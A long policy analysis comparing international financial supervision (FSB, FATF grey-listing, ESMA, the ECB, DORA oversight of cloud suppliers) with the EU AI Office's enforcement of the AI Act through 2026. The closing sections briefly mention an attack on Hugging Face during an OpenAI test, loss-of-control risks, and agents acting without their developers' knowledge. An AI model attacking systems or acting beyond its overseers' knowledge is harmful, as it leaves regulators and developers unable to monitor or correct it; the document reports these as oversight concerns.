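The Financial Stability Board (FSB) grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, a weaker body set up in 1999 by finance ministers and central bank governors from the G7, a group of seven rich countries. The forum gathered existing financial standards and chose 12 to promote worldwide. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) says the forum had a basic legitimacy problem because it left out the countries whose practices it hoped to change, which made those countries feel less committed to the standards. New Rules for Global Finance's *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013) adds that the forum did little of note before the 2008 crisis.

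At their London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders replaced the Financial Stability Forum with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which had more members and a wider mandate. Under its current charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012), the FSB looks for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinates the bodies that write standards, including the Basel Committee. It also develops standards on subjects that no other body covers. Its members come from 24 countries and territories and the EU, and include finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The IMF and the World Bank are also members.

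The plenary of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) makes all decisions by consensus. Each country's number of seats depends on the size of its economy and financial markets and on how it organises its financial authorities. The United States, for example, has three member authorities, and Singapore has one. Countries outside the FSB can express their views through six regional consultative groups but have no part in the final decision. The FSB reports to G20 finance ministers and leaders.

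The FSB has a few dozen staff in Basel and depends heavily on the Bank for International Settlements for funding. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Tim Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, called it a "fourth pillar" of global economic governance beside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, but it cannot lend governments money on conditions, as the IMF can, or authorise trade retaliation, as the World Trade Organization can.

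Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) agree to peer reviews. The Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Financial Stability Board Handbook for Peer Reviews* describes two kinds. A thematic review compares how all members have applied one policy. A country review examines a single member, particularly whether it has acted on recommendations from an earlier IMF and World Bank assessment. A review of the United States, summarised in the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *FSB publishes peer review of the United States*, praised its progress on monitoring risks to the whole financial system but drew attention to the fragmented structure of American regulation. The FSB can publish such criticism, but it cannot merge the agencies, which only Congress could do.

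The FSB's strength is that its plenary brings together central bank governors, deputy finance ministers and heads of regulators, who have the authority to start writing a rule when they return home. A request from G20 leaders gives them a deadline. Since 2011 the FSB has published a list of the banks whose failure would threaten the global financial system, and national regulators require those banks to hold extra capital. In 2015 the FSB also agreed on how much loss-absorbing debt these banks should hold for a bail-in, and the main home countries wrote versions of that standard into their rules. Mark Carney, who chaired the FSB at the time, has since compared a proposed AI forum with the FSB.

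Where governments disagree about whether to regulate at all, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) achieves less. It published a framework for crypto-assets in July 2023, after several large crypto firms had collapsed. A thematic peer review in October 2025 found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how countries had applied it. The FSB had sought common rules for companies that can move easily between countries, but it could only publish the findings and ask members to go further.

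### The Financial Action Task Force

The FATF has no more formal power than the other networks, but it can put a country at a real disadvantage. The G7 founded it in 1989 together with the European Commission and eight other countries. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies modelled on it extend its standards to some 200 jurisdictions.

The FATF's standards are its 40 Recommendations, under which each country should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, require banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and keep track of who really owns companies. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries judge whether a country's laws meet the Recommendations and whether they work in practice. A country whose money-laundering law meets the Recommendations can still do badly if prosecutors never use it.

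*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes the steps of an FATF evaluation. The secretariat sets the timetable at least six months before the evaluators travel. The team usually has about five experts, with at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement, and spends around ten working days in the country. The FATF's plenary discusses the report at least 27 weeks after the visit. In the meantime, the country can comment on drafts and contest its ratings, but the plenary makes the final decision.

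A country with poor results normally gets an observation period to fix the worst problems. If it does not make enough progress, the plenary may put it on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", which is for countries working on a plan agreed with the FATF. The black list is for high-risk countries that are not cooperating, and the FATF asks other governments to apply stricter checks and sometimes countermeasures to them. The FATF updates both lists every February, June and October. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries, including Pakistan, Panama and Morocco, and the black list had only Iran and North Korea.

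### What grey-listing costs a country

Grey-listing prohibits no transactions, so it is not obvious that it harms a country's economy, and five early studies reached conflicting conclusions. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), a later IMF working paper, examined quarterly data for emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Its main estimates cover 81 countries, 28 of which had been grey-listed.

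Money may also leave a listed country for reasons other than the listing, such as an American interest rate rise or a downgrade of the government's credit rating. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression, so they chose among them with a machine-learning method called double-selection lasso. The method picks the variables that best predict capital inflows and, separately, those that best predict grey-listing. A final regression includes every variable from either set and estimates the remaining link between listing and inflows. The second selection guards against dropping a variable that is only modestly related to inflows but strongly related to listing.

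Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. Because the figures are shares of quarterly GDP, a country producing $10 billion a quarter would receive about $760 million less in each quarter of that period. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank lending all declined. The 95% confidence interval, 4.6% to 10.5%, expresses uncertainty about the average. Individual countries could do much better or much worse, although Kida and Paetzold read the interval as the range in which most countries' losses fall.

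The estimate drops to 4.8% with a window of one quarter on either side of the announcement and rises to 8.2% with four. A wider window captures investors who act early or late, but also more unrelated events. Quarters around a listing make up only about 0.7% of the sample, so a few unusual cases could have a large influence, although the result held when Kida and Paetzold artificially increased that share. More seriously, the analysis cannot control for factors the data do not record. If a corruption scandal frightened investors and also led to the listing, part of the fall would wrongly count as the effect of the list.

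In a newer study of 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, Lagarda and Verastegui estimate a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million a quarter in the example above. They also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication, to separate the effect of the list from anything investors had already learned during the evaluation, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their 1.3% to 2.6% estimate deserves more weight than the 7.6% because it rests on more listings and agrees with the drop at publication. The loss is still considerable for a small economy, and only 40% to 70% of it was recovered after a country left the list.

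International banks assign each country a risk rating, often with an automated system that uses the FATF's lists. A grey-listing can raise that rating, so that a payment or loan to the country needs more checks. Some business is then no longer worth the cost, and the bank drops the customer or closes its relationship with a local bank. Lagarda and Verastegui call this "market enforcement", a term they take from the political scientist Julia Morse.

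Banks react to the lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) because their own regulators can punish them. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over failures to control money laundering and breaches of sanctions. An international bank with American operations therefore has good reason to be cautious about a listed country, even when no law specifies what it must do. The FATF has no treaty, but its lists carry weight because the United States and other large financial centres already have enforcement powers over banks. Jurisdictional certification for AI would use market access in a similar way.

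The list works best against countries that need foreign banks and can satisfy the FATF without giving up too much. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies, especially those most open to trade and capital. Iran and North Korea had already lost most of their access to international finance through sanctions, and years on the black list did not make them comply. A loss of investment is also not evidence that less money was laundered. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unrecorded flows around listings, which suggests that some money moved into informal channels that are harder for officials to monitor.

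### Accountability, power and exclusion

The best-known defence of networks is *A New World Order* (2004), by the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter. She describes regulators, judges and legislators dealing directly with their foreign counterparts instead of leaving everything to diplomats, and argues that this lets governments handle global problems without a world government. Officials in a network still answer to their own legislatures and courts, and their agreements bind nobody until a national process adopts them. Slaughter accepts that networks could become closed clubs. She wants them to admit any government agency able to take part, and legislators to form their own networks to monitor them.

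In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), Pierre-Hugues Verdier argues that the main weakness of these networks is regulators' ties to their national governments. He expects a regulator who answers to a national legislature to put national interests first, including those of powerful domestic companies. Networks can therefore succeed when everyone benefits from the same rule, such as a common format for reporting data, but they struggle when an agreement creates winners and losers or when a country can gain by letting others bear the burden of complying. *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) takes his claim to be that members can simply ignore a network. It cites as counterexamples common standards on bank capital and accounting, and countries' recognition of each other's decisions on drugs.

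Newman and Zaring (2013) observe in *Regulatory Networks* that scholars of international relations have paid particular attention to a separate concern, power inside networks. The first Basel capital standard is an example. In 1987 American and British regulators announced a common standard. Japanese banks needed access to New York and London, so Japan had a strong reason to join a wider agreement, and the Basel Committee reached one the following year. The reply to Verdier is right to count bank capital as an achievement, but the threat of losing access to two large markets helped to produce it, and a network of smaller countries could not have made that threat.

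The American response to the 2017 Basel package supports both Slaughter and Verdier. American officials agreed to the package in Basel, then had to propose it at home, where banks and politicians objected and the agencies withdrew their draft. Slaughter could fairly call this accountability, since domestic rulemaking kept a foreign committee from imposing a rule on Americans against their wishes. Verdier could call it exactly the failure he predicted, because the same process lets a country abandon a good standard when, as here, the costs fall on its own large banks and the benefits of a safer financial system are spread across the world.

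It also matters whom regulators listen to at home. Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, reports on a lawsuit accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to shape the new proposal. The Federal Reserve asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature while the rules were pending, and the accusation remains unproven. Even a fair national process would exclude people abroad. If an American bank fails and does damage in Brazil, Brazilians will suffer from a rule they had no vote on. Brazil at least has a seat on the Basel Committee, but most countries that apply the committee's standards do not.

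The FSB corrected the worst of its predecessor's exclusions by admitting emerging economies, but most countries still have only a consultative role. This has caused less resentment than it might have, because the FSB only advises and so needs less legitimacy than a body that can do harm. It cannot penalize outsiders for ignoring it, and its members can ignore it too, as the crypto review showed.

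The FATF can do harm, and outsiders have borne much of it. Its first public list of uncooperative jurisdictions, in June 2000, named 15 non-members, including Nauru, Dominica and the Cook Islands. Their governments had not helped to write the Recommendations, and their voters could not remove the officials who did. Slaughter's argument fails here because accountability to American or French voters does not protect a shopkeeper in Nauru whose bank loses its foreign partner. The shopkeeper also cannot appeal to the FATF against a decision that the foreign bank made for commercial reasons.

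The FATF does sometimes grey-list its own members, as it did with Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. In 2024 it changed its criteria to concentrate on members and richer countries and to give the poorest countries longer to make reforms. It has never listed the United States, although a 2016 evaluation gave the country the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

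Verdier's view that networks are weak holds better for powerful members than for others. A small country that depends on foreign banks cannot safely ignore the FATF. The United States can, because banks everywhere need dollars and will not stop dealing with the country that issues them.

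## From colleges to single supervisors in European finance

The European Union has tried all three designs on credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The agencies at first followed a voluntary international code, and a network of European securities regulators monitored compliance. In 2009 the EU introduced binding rules and a college of regulators for each agency. In 2011 it abolished the colleges and made a single authority responsible for supervising the agencies. It has since put the largest euro-area banks under one supervisor and begun joint oversight of the technology companies that banks depend on.

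### Colleges for credit rating agencies

Before the 2008 crisis, rating agencies gave high grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. European governments could do little. Most agencies had their headquarters outside the EU, and most member states did not regulate them, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 on credit rating agencies* (2009). The regulation required foreign agencies to set up an EU subsidiary that European regulators could inspect and punish. Agencies had a strong reason to comply, because European banks and insurers could no longer use an unregistered agency's ratings to meet their regulatory requirements unless a registered agency endorsed those ratings.

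The home regulator was the one in the EU country where the agency had its registered office. It had to set up a college within ten working days of receiving an application. Regulators elsewhere could join if, for example, the agency's ratings were widely used in their markets. The members chose a "facilitator" to chair the college and had 60 working days, or 90 in complicated cases, to examine the application together. With the other steps, registration could take 150 working days, about seven months.

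Under the European Union's original rules, the home regulator had to refuse a rating agency's application to register if the college's members could not agree on it. Each host therefore had a veto over registration, unlike hosts in a bank college, but it had less influence over punishment. For example, the home regulator had to consult the college before suspending an agency's ratings, but if members still disagreed after 15 working days, it could decide alone and explain why. Hosts could also take some measures within their own territory.

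The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) argued that supervising credit rating agencies through colleges of national regulators would work badly. It expected the college for Moody's to have 14 regulators, seven of them home regulators because Moody's had subsidiaries in seven EU countries. Standard & Poor's would have 13 regulators and Fitch nine. These three groups had more than 90% of the world market.

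The Commission's main objection was that rating work has no clear location. An analyst in Germany might rate a French insurer with a colleague in Paris, and investors anywhere could then use the rating. Both countries' regulators might claim the case, or neither might. A large agency could move work to the country with the lightest supervision. A home regulator, which answers to its own government, might also assign few staff to an agency whose ratings mattered mostly abroad. Host regulators could not charge fees to the agency, so they had less reason to put effort into the college.

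These were predictions, which the Commission published in June 2010, before any college had started work. It also acknowledged that legislators had accepted a "complex and heavy structure" because they were in a hurry to keep their promise to the G20 to regulate the agencies. The European Parliament and some member states had wanted a central supervisor from the start, and the 2009 regulation itself said that colleges should not be the long-term solution. The EU's change of course is therefore weak evidence that colleges fail.

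By 2010, the EU no longer had to build a central authority for one small industry. In 2008 the Commission had rejected a dedicated agency for rating companies as disproportionate, although the companies generally favoured one. In February 2009 an expert group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the IMF, proposed new European authorities for banking, insurance and securities. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) opened in January 2011, and rating agencies were the first companies it supervised directly.

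The transfer met little political resistance. Parliament approved it by 611 votes to 15, according to the European Parliament's *Credit rating agencies* (2010). But *Credit rating agencies (Regulation)*, a policy brief by the German think tank cep, called centralisation justifiable but not absolutely necessary and questioned whether EU law allowed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 513/2011* (2011) became law in May 2011, 20 months after the rules that created the colleges. National regulators finished some registrations already under way, including that of Moody's German company in October 2011.

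### ESMA's powers and fines

ESMA alone registers and supervises rating agencies in the EU. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect offices. It can fine an agency for a past breach and, if a breach is continuing, charge a periodic penalty that grows until the agency complies. It can also suspend the use of an agency's ratings for regulatory purposes, temporarily stop it from issuing new ones or, as a last resort, withdraw its registration. ESMA supervises how agencies work, including their controls and conflicts of interest, but neither it nor any government may interfere with the content of a rating.

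National regulators kept some influence, because their heads vote on ESMA's decisions as members of its Board of Supervisors. Even a country with no rating agency now has a vote on how ESMA treats the agencies. Under the college system, the home regulator could have imposed a sanction over that country's objections. Agencies can appeal ESMA's decisions to a board of appeal and then to the EU's courts. In 2019 the appeal board sent decisions against four Nordic banks that had issued ratings without authorisation back to ESMA, which then issued public notices and imposed no fines.

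ESMA has little freedom over the size of a fine. Under the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, EU institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers to an agency but not broad choices of economic policy. The law therefore sets a formula for fines, and ESMA's *Sanctions and Enforcement* page states that the agency cannot deviate from it.

The formula produced a small fine for Moody's German company in June 2026. ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2026) found that the company had for years sent ESMA incomplete or wrong data about its ratings. In 2018, for example, when Moody's moved this reporting from its British company to the German one because of Brexit, an error removed 2,702 ratings from official performance statistics. The law sets the basic fine for poor internal controls at between €500,000 and €750,000, and Moody's revenue put its fine at the top of that range. ESMA added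 €375,000 because the breach had lasted more than six months and subtracted €300,000 because Moody's had voluntarily rebuilt its system, which left €825,000 for this breach. The fines for all four breaches came to €2.145 million.

The fine was a little over 1% of the German company's 2025 revenue, which was between €185 million and €190 million. For the American parent, which takes in more than $7 billion a year, it was trivial. The law allows a fine of up to 20% of an agency's annual turnover, about €37 million here, but the fixed amounts in the formula kept the total far below that. The case was also slow. ESMA first noticed wrongly classified ratings in 2019, its supervisors referred the matter for formal investigation in December 2024, and the board decided 18 months later.

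Including this case, ESMA's published fines for breaches of the rating rules since 2014 total about €18.5 million. The largest, €5.13 million in 2019, went to three Fitch companies, partly for issuing new ratings despite a conflict of interest involving a large shareholder. Fines of this size are unlikely to deter a global agency. Losing its registration would hurt far more, but ESMA's enforcement list contains no such case. Moody's companies held almost 30% of the EU market in 2025, and investors could not quickly replace their ratings. Any regulator has this difficulty with a supplier its market cannot do without.

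The 2011 law included a promise that ESMA's power to fine rating agencies would not set a precedent for penalties in other fields. ESMA now also supervises and can fine companies that run databases of derivatives trades or administer important financial benchmarks. In July 2026 the EU published procedures for ESMA to fine companies that rate businesses on environmental and social criteria, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA publishes fee and penalty rules for ESG ratings providers* (2026). Once a central supervisor existed, legislators found it easier to expand its role than to set up new colleges.

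### One supervisor for large euro-area banks

Banks were a harder case because governments may have to pay when banks fail. After 2008, euro-area governments borrowed heavily to rescue banks, and the banks held large amounts of their own governments' debt, so financial trouble in either could spread to the other. In June 2012 Spain asked other euro-area countries for up to €100 billion to recapitalise its banks. That month euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into banks, but only once a single supervisor was in place. Countries such as Germany did not want to pay for losses that another country's supervisor had allowed to build up.

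The leaders gave bank supervision to the European Central Bank (ECB) because an unused clause in the EU's founding treaty let governments transfer it there by unanimous vote. The ECB and national authorities together form the Single Supervisory Mechanism. In its first year of preparation, the ECB examined the balance sheets of 130 banks and found a combined capital shortfall of €25 billion. It took over supervision in November 2014, less than two and a half years after the leaders' decision.

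The ECB directly supervises the banks it classes as significant. A bank normally qualifies if it has more than €30 billion in assets, is one of the three largest in its country or is very large compared with the national economy. In the system's early years, nearly 130 banks qualified, with about 80% of euro-area bank assets, according to the National Audit Office of Finland. National authorities still supervise several thousand smaller banks day to day, under ECB guidance, and the ECB can take over supervision of any of them. A German state-owned development bank, Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, argued that it was too safe to need ECB supervision, but the EU's highest court rejected its case in 2019.

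Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff. The team for a French bank with Italian and Belgian subsidiaries, for instance, has supervisors from all three countries. An ECB official, usually not from the bank's home country, leads each team, and national coordinators direct the staff from each authority. The team reads the bank's reports, meets its managers and proposes how much capital the bank should hold. This work resembles that of a core college, but the team reports to a body that can make decisions. A Supervisory Board, on which every participating country has a vote, drafts the decision, which takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects.

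National supervisors know the local banks, language and law, so the ECB needs their staff, but it does not control how many they send. The European Court of Auditors identified this as a serious weakness in its 2016 report. According to the Oxford Business Law Blog (2016), the auditors found that the ECB depended too heavily on national supervisors' resources and had too little control over important parts of its own work. Central Banking's *Auditors’ report notes staffing and governance issues at ECB arm* adds that national authorities were providing too few inspectors and that the Supervisory Board was overburdened. The auditors did credit the ECB with setting up a complex system quickly.

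In 2023 the auditors found that nine of 22 national supervisors were still not supplying enough people for the joint teams, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). The ECB also took too long to issue its decisions on how much extra capital each bank needed. The auditors recommended that it finish within ten months of the date to which a bank's figures refer, as Paperjam reported. Unlike a college, the ECB had joint powers to make banks cover the risks it found. Investment Officer quotes the auditors' judgment that the ECB's assessments of credit risk were generally good, but that it did not use these powers efficiently.

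A central supervisor can act quickly when a bank is about to fail. On 6 June 2017 the ECB declared that Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, was failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency created after the crisis to deal with failing banks, sold Banco Popular overnight to its rival Santander for one euro, without using government money. *Crisis management by the European Central Bank* describes a later review in which auditors found that the ECB had a substantial framework for such cases but needed better guidance for staff on when to intervene early and when to declare a bank failing.

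National budgets still mattered, though. Later that month the ECB declared two banks in Italy's Veneto region to be failing. The Resolution Board decided that European action was not in the public interest, and Italy wound the banks up under its own law, with up to €17 billion of public money and guarantees. Euro-area countries have also never agreed on a common deposit insurance scheme. They share bank supervision more fully than the cost of bank failures, the same issue that divided the governments in the Fortis rescue.

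The ECB's independence makes it hard to hold to account as a supervisor. It reports to the European Parliament, but the European Court of Auditors may examine only the "operational efficiency" of its management. The auditors complained that the ECB had prevented a full audit for their 2016 report by withholding documents, according to Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight* (2016). Centralisation also stopped national auditors from examining the supervision of their countries' largest banks, before there was a full replacement for that check. The presidents of the German and Dutch audit courts called this a risky gap in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Risky audit gaps in banking supervision* (2017). The ECB and the European auditors signed an agreement on access to information in 2019, but it did not widen the auditors' legal mandate.

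### Technology suppliers to banks

Banks rely on outside companies for cloud computing, data and software, and a few of these companies serve many banks. In October 2025 a fault in an Amazon data-centre region in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including some British banks' apps. A bank supervisor could tell a bank to manage such risks, but it had no direct authority over providers like Amazon. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives European authorities some direct authority over such providers.

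ESMA and its two sister authorities, the European Banking Authority and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, first designate the suppliers that are "critical" to the EU's financial system. Financial companies must keep registers of their technology contracts, which the authorities collect to see which companies depend on which suppliers. With national regulators, the authorities then assess how much damage a supplier's failure would do to the financial system, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. A supplier can contest its designation before it becomes final.

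The authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025, in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Its 19 companies include large cloud providers, data centre operators and makers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services. The French telecoms company Orange is also listed, but many of the others have parent companies outside the EU.

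One of the three authorities becomes each supplier's lead overseer, depending on whether banks, insurers or securities firms hold the largest share of its financial customers' assets. The lead overseer works through a joint examination team with staff from the European authorities and the customers' national regulators. The team examines, for example, how the supplier protects its systems, tests its backups and lets customers move to a competitor. As in a joint supervisory team at the ECB, one European official coordinates the work and national regulators provide much of the knowledge.

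But a lead overseer has much weaker powers than the ECB and can only recommend changes to a supplier. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation or explain why not, and the lead overseer can make a refusal public. DORA allows daily penalties if a supplier withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation, but not if it rejects the recommendation itself. The penalties can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover and run for up to six months. A supplier with €73 billion in annual turnover could face €2 million a day, or about €365 million in total, far more than any fine ESMA has imposed on a rating agency.

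If a supplier leaves a serious risk unaddressed, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of its service. This would threaten the supplier's income without requiring authority over its headquarters. It could also disrupt the banks the law is meant to protect, since the authorities designate a supplier partly because it is hard to replace. By December 2026 the 19 companies had been under this oversight for only a year, too short a time to judge whether suppliers will accept recommendations they dislike.

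This is the closest financial parallel to the position of most governments towards frontier AI developers. In both cases, the companies are largely foreign, their services are hard to do without, and the host authorities' best leverage is control over local customers. DORA also requires financial companies to stop using a supplier from outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. But staff at a subsidiary in Dublin may know little about systems that engineers in Seattle design and run. European inspectors can visit premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities do not object.

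The parallel also has limits, because DORA is about keeping the services that financial companies depend on secure and running. Google and Microsoft both develop AI models, but they are on the list because they provide such services. DORA has no rules on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could attack another company during testing. It would also have little effect on a developer with few European financial customers.

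### What made centralising possible

The EU could centralise financial supervision because its members had already agreed to a treaty that allowed it. ESMA's powers over rating agencies rest on a general clause about harmonising the single market, and the ECB's powers rest on a previously unused clause about bank supervision. Neither transfer of power required every national parliament to ratify a new treaty, and member states had long accepted that EU law overrides national law.

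They also had a legislature that could write that common law. The 2011 regulation that Parliament and the member governments passed applied across the EU without a national vote. The Basel Committee, by contrast, agreed on its output floor in 2017 and was still waiting for American rules nine years later. Elected members of the European Parliament could amend the proposal, which gave the result more democratic support than an agreement among regulators would have had.

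A common court settled disputes about the new powers, including the German development bank's case and Britain's challenge to ESMA's emergency power to restrict short selling, which is betting that a share's price will fall. Britain lost in 2014 and accepted the ruling. Without such a court, a government that believed a central body had exceeded its powers could have stopped cooperating.

Crises made reform urgent, but they don't fully explain why the EU created single supervisors. Rating agencies would probably have stayed under voluntary rules without the crash of 2008, and euro-area governments would have been very unlikely to give up supervision of their largest banks without the debt crisis of 2012. But the 2008 crisis also hit the United States, Japan and the rest of the G20, which responded with colleges and the Financial Stability Board. Only the EU went as far as a single supervisor,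 and it already had a treaty, a legislature and a court to build on.

The world has none of these three for AI. It has treaties and courts on particular subjects, such as the International Court of Justice, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China, and neither accepts that court's compulsory jurisdiction. An AI disaster might create the urgency, but governments would still have to negotiate the rest during the emergency, and at least two of those governments would have domestic companies they might want to protect.

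Even in Europe, central supervisors have authority only where shared law applies. When Britain left the EU's legal order at the end of 2020, its Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising rating agencies there. DORA depends less on a shared legal order with the home state, because its leverage comes from customers inside the EU. A large host market could use the same kind of leverage on its own, but it would still need the home government's cooperation to inspect the places where the most important work happens.

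## The EU's central regulator for general-purpose AI

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), is the only multinational regulator with binding powers over frontier AI developers. The EU's shared legal order made it possible, as it did central supervision by ESMA and the European Central Bank. But most of the companies the AI Office regulates have their headquarters and engineers outside the EU. The Office is also part of a political institution, whereas ESMA and the ECB are separate bodies.

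### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act treats a model separately from the products that companies build with it. The AI Office alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, while national authorities police most uses of AI. For example, if a hospital in Germany buys a diagnostic tool that another company built on an OpenAI model, German authorities check the tool and the AI Office checks the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two exceptions: the AI Office also oversees products that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

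Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Developers of these models must test and secure them, reduce the risks of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, offers developers one way to show that they comply.

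Some national authorities are not ready to do their part. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the Commission has criticised Estonia for delay. The minister responsible, Liisa Pakosta, said the necessary decisions could come early in the next parliament's term, and that she would prefer central EU oversight.

### The AI Board and the scientific panel

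The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the AI Office and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model and inform it of enforcement measures, but the Board cannot block them. National regulators vote on how ESMA treats Moody's, so governments have more influence there than over how the AI Office treats OpenAI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November under an Irish chair and endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term.

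The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most are academics. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the test for systemic risk. The second ground matters when a developer has not declared that its model meets the test. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact point for the developer.

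After an alert, the AI Office informs the Board and may investigate. The law does not require it to act, although a reasoned warning from its own experts would be awkward to ignore. It can also investigate without an alert. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether humans can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

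People outside these bodies can also raise concerns, but their options depend on who they are. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Insiders can report anonymously, and a company that builds on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer, but a user who suspects that a model is dangerous has no equivalent route.

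### Powers since August 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face attack happened between those dates. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the attack to 9 July 2026, during an OpenAI test.

The mildest power is to request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. To do this, it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. The developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw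 it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* puts 3% of OpenAI's 2025 turnover at slightly less than €400 million. The power to fine makes the AI Office stronger than the lead overseers of banks' technology suppliers, who cannot penalize a company for rejecting their recommendations. Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

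### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If he is right, the AI Office began using its powers 22 days after it got them. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

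More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 companies got questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, independent testing and how developers monitor a model after release. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outside experts should conduct evaluations.

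Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request about AI products under the AI Office's control, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The rules for models are stricter, since the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission fine a developer for not complying with a request. A request by formal decision would still be a clearer sign that the Commission was building a case.

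In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned publicly that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office took the next formal step in October, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

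On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Virkkunen said that developers did report incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the Commission believed the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying other companies had had incidents too. OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

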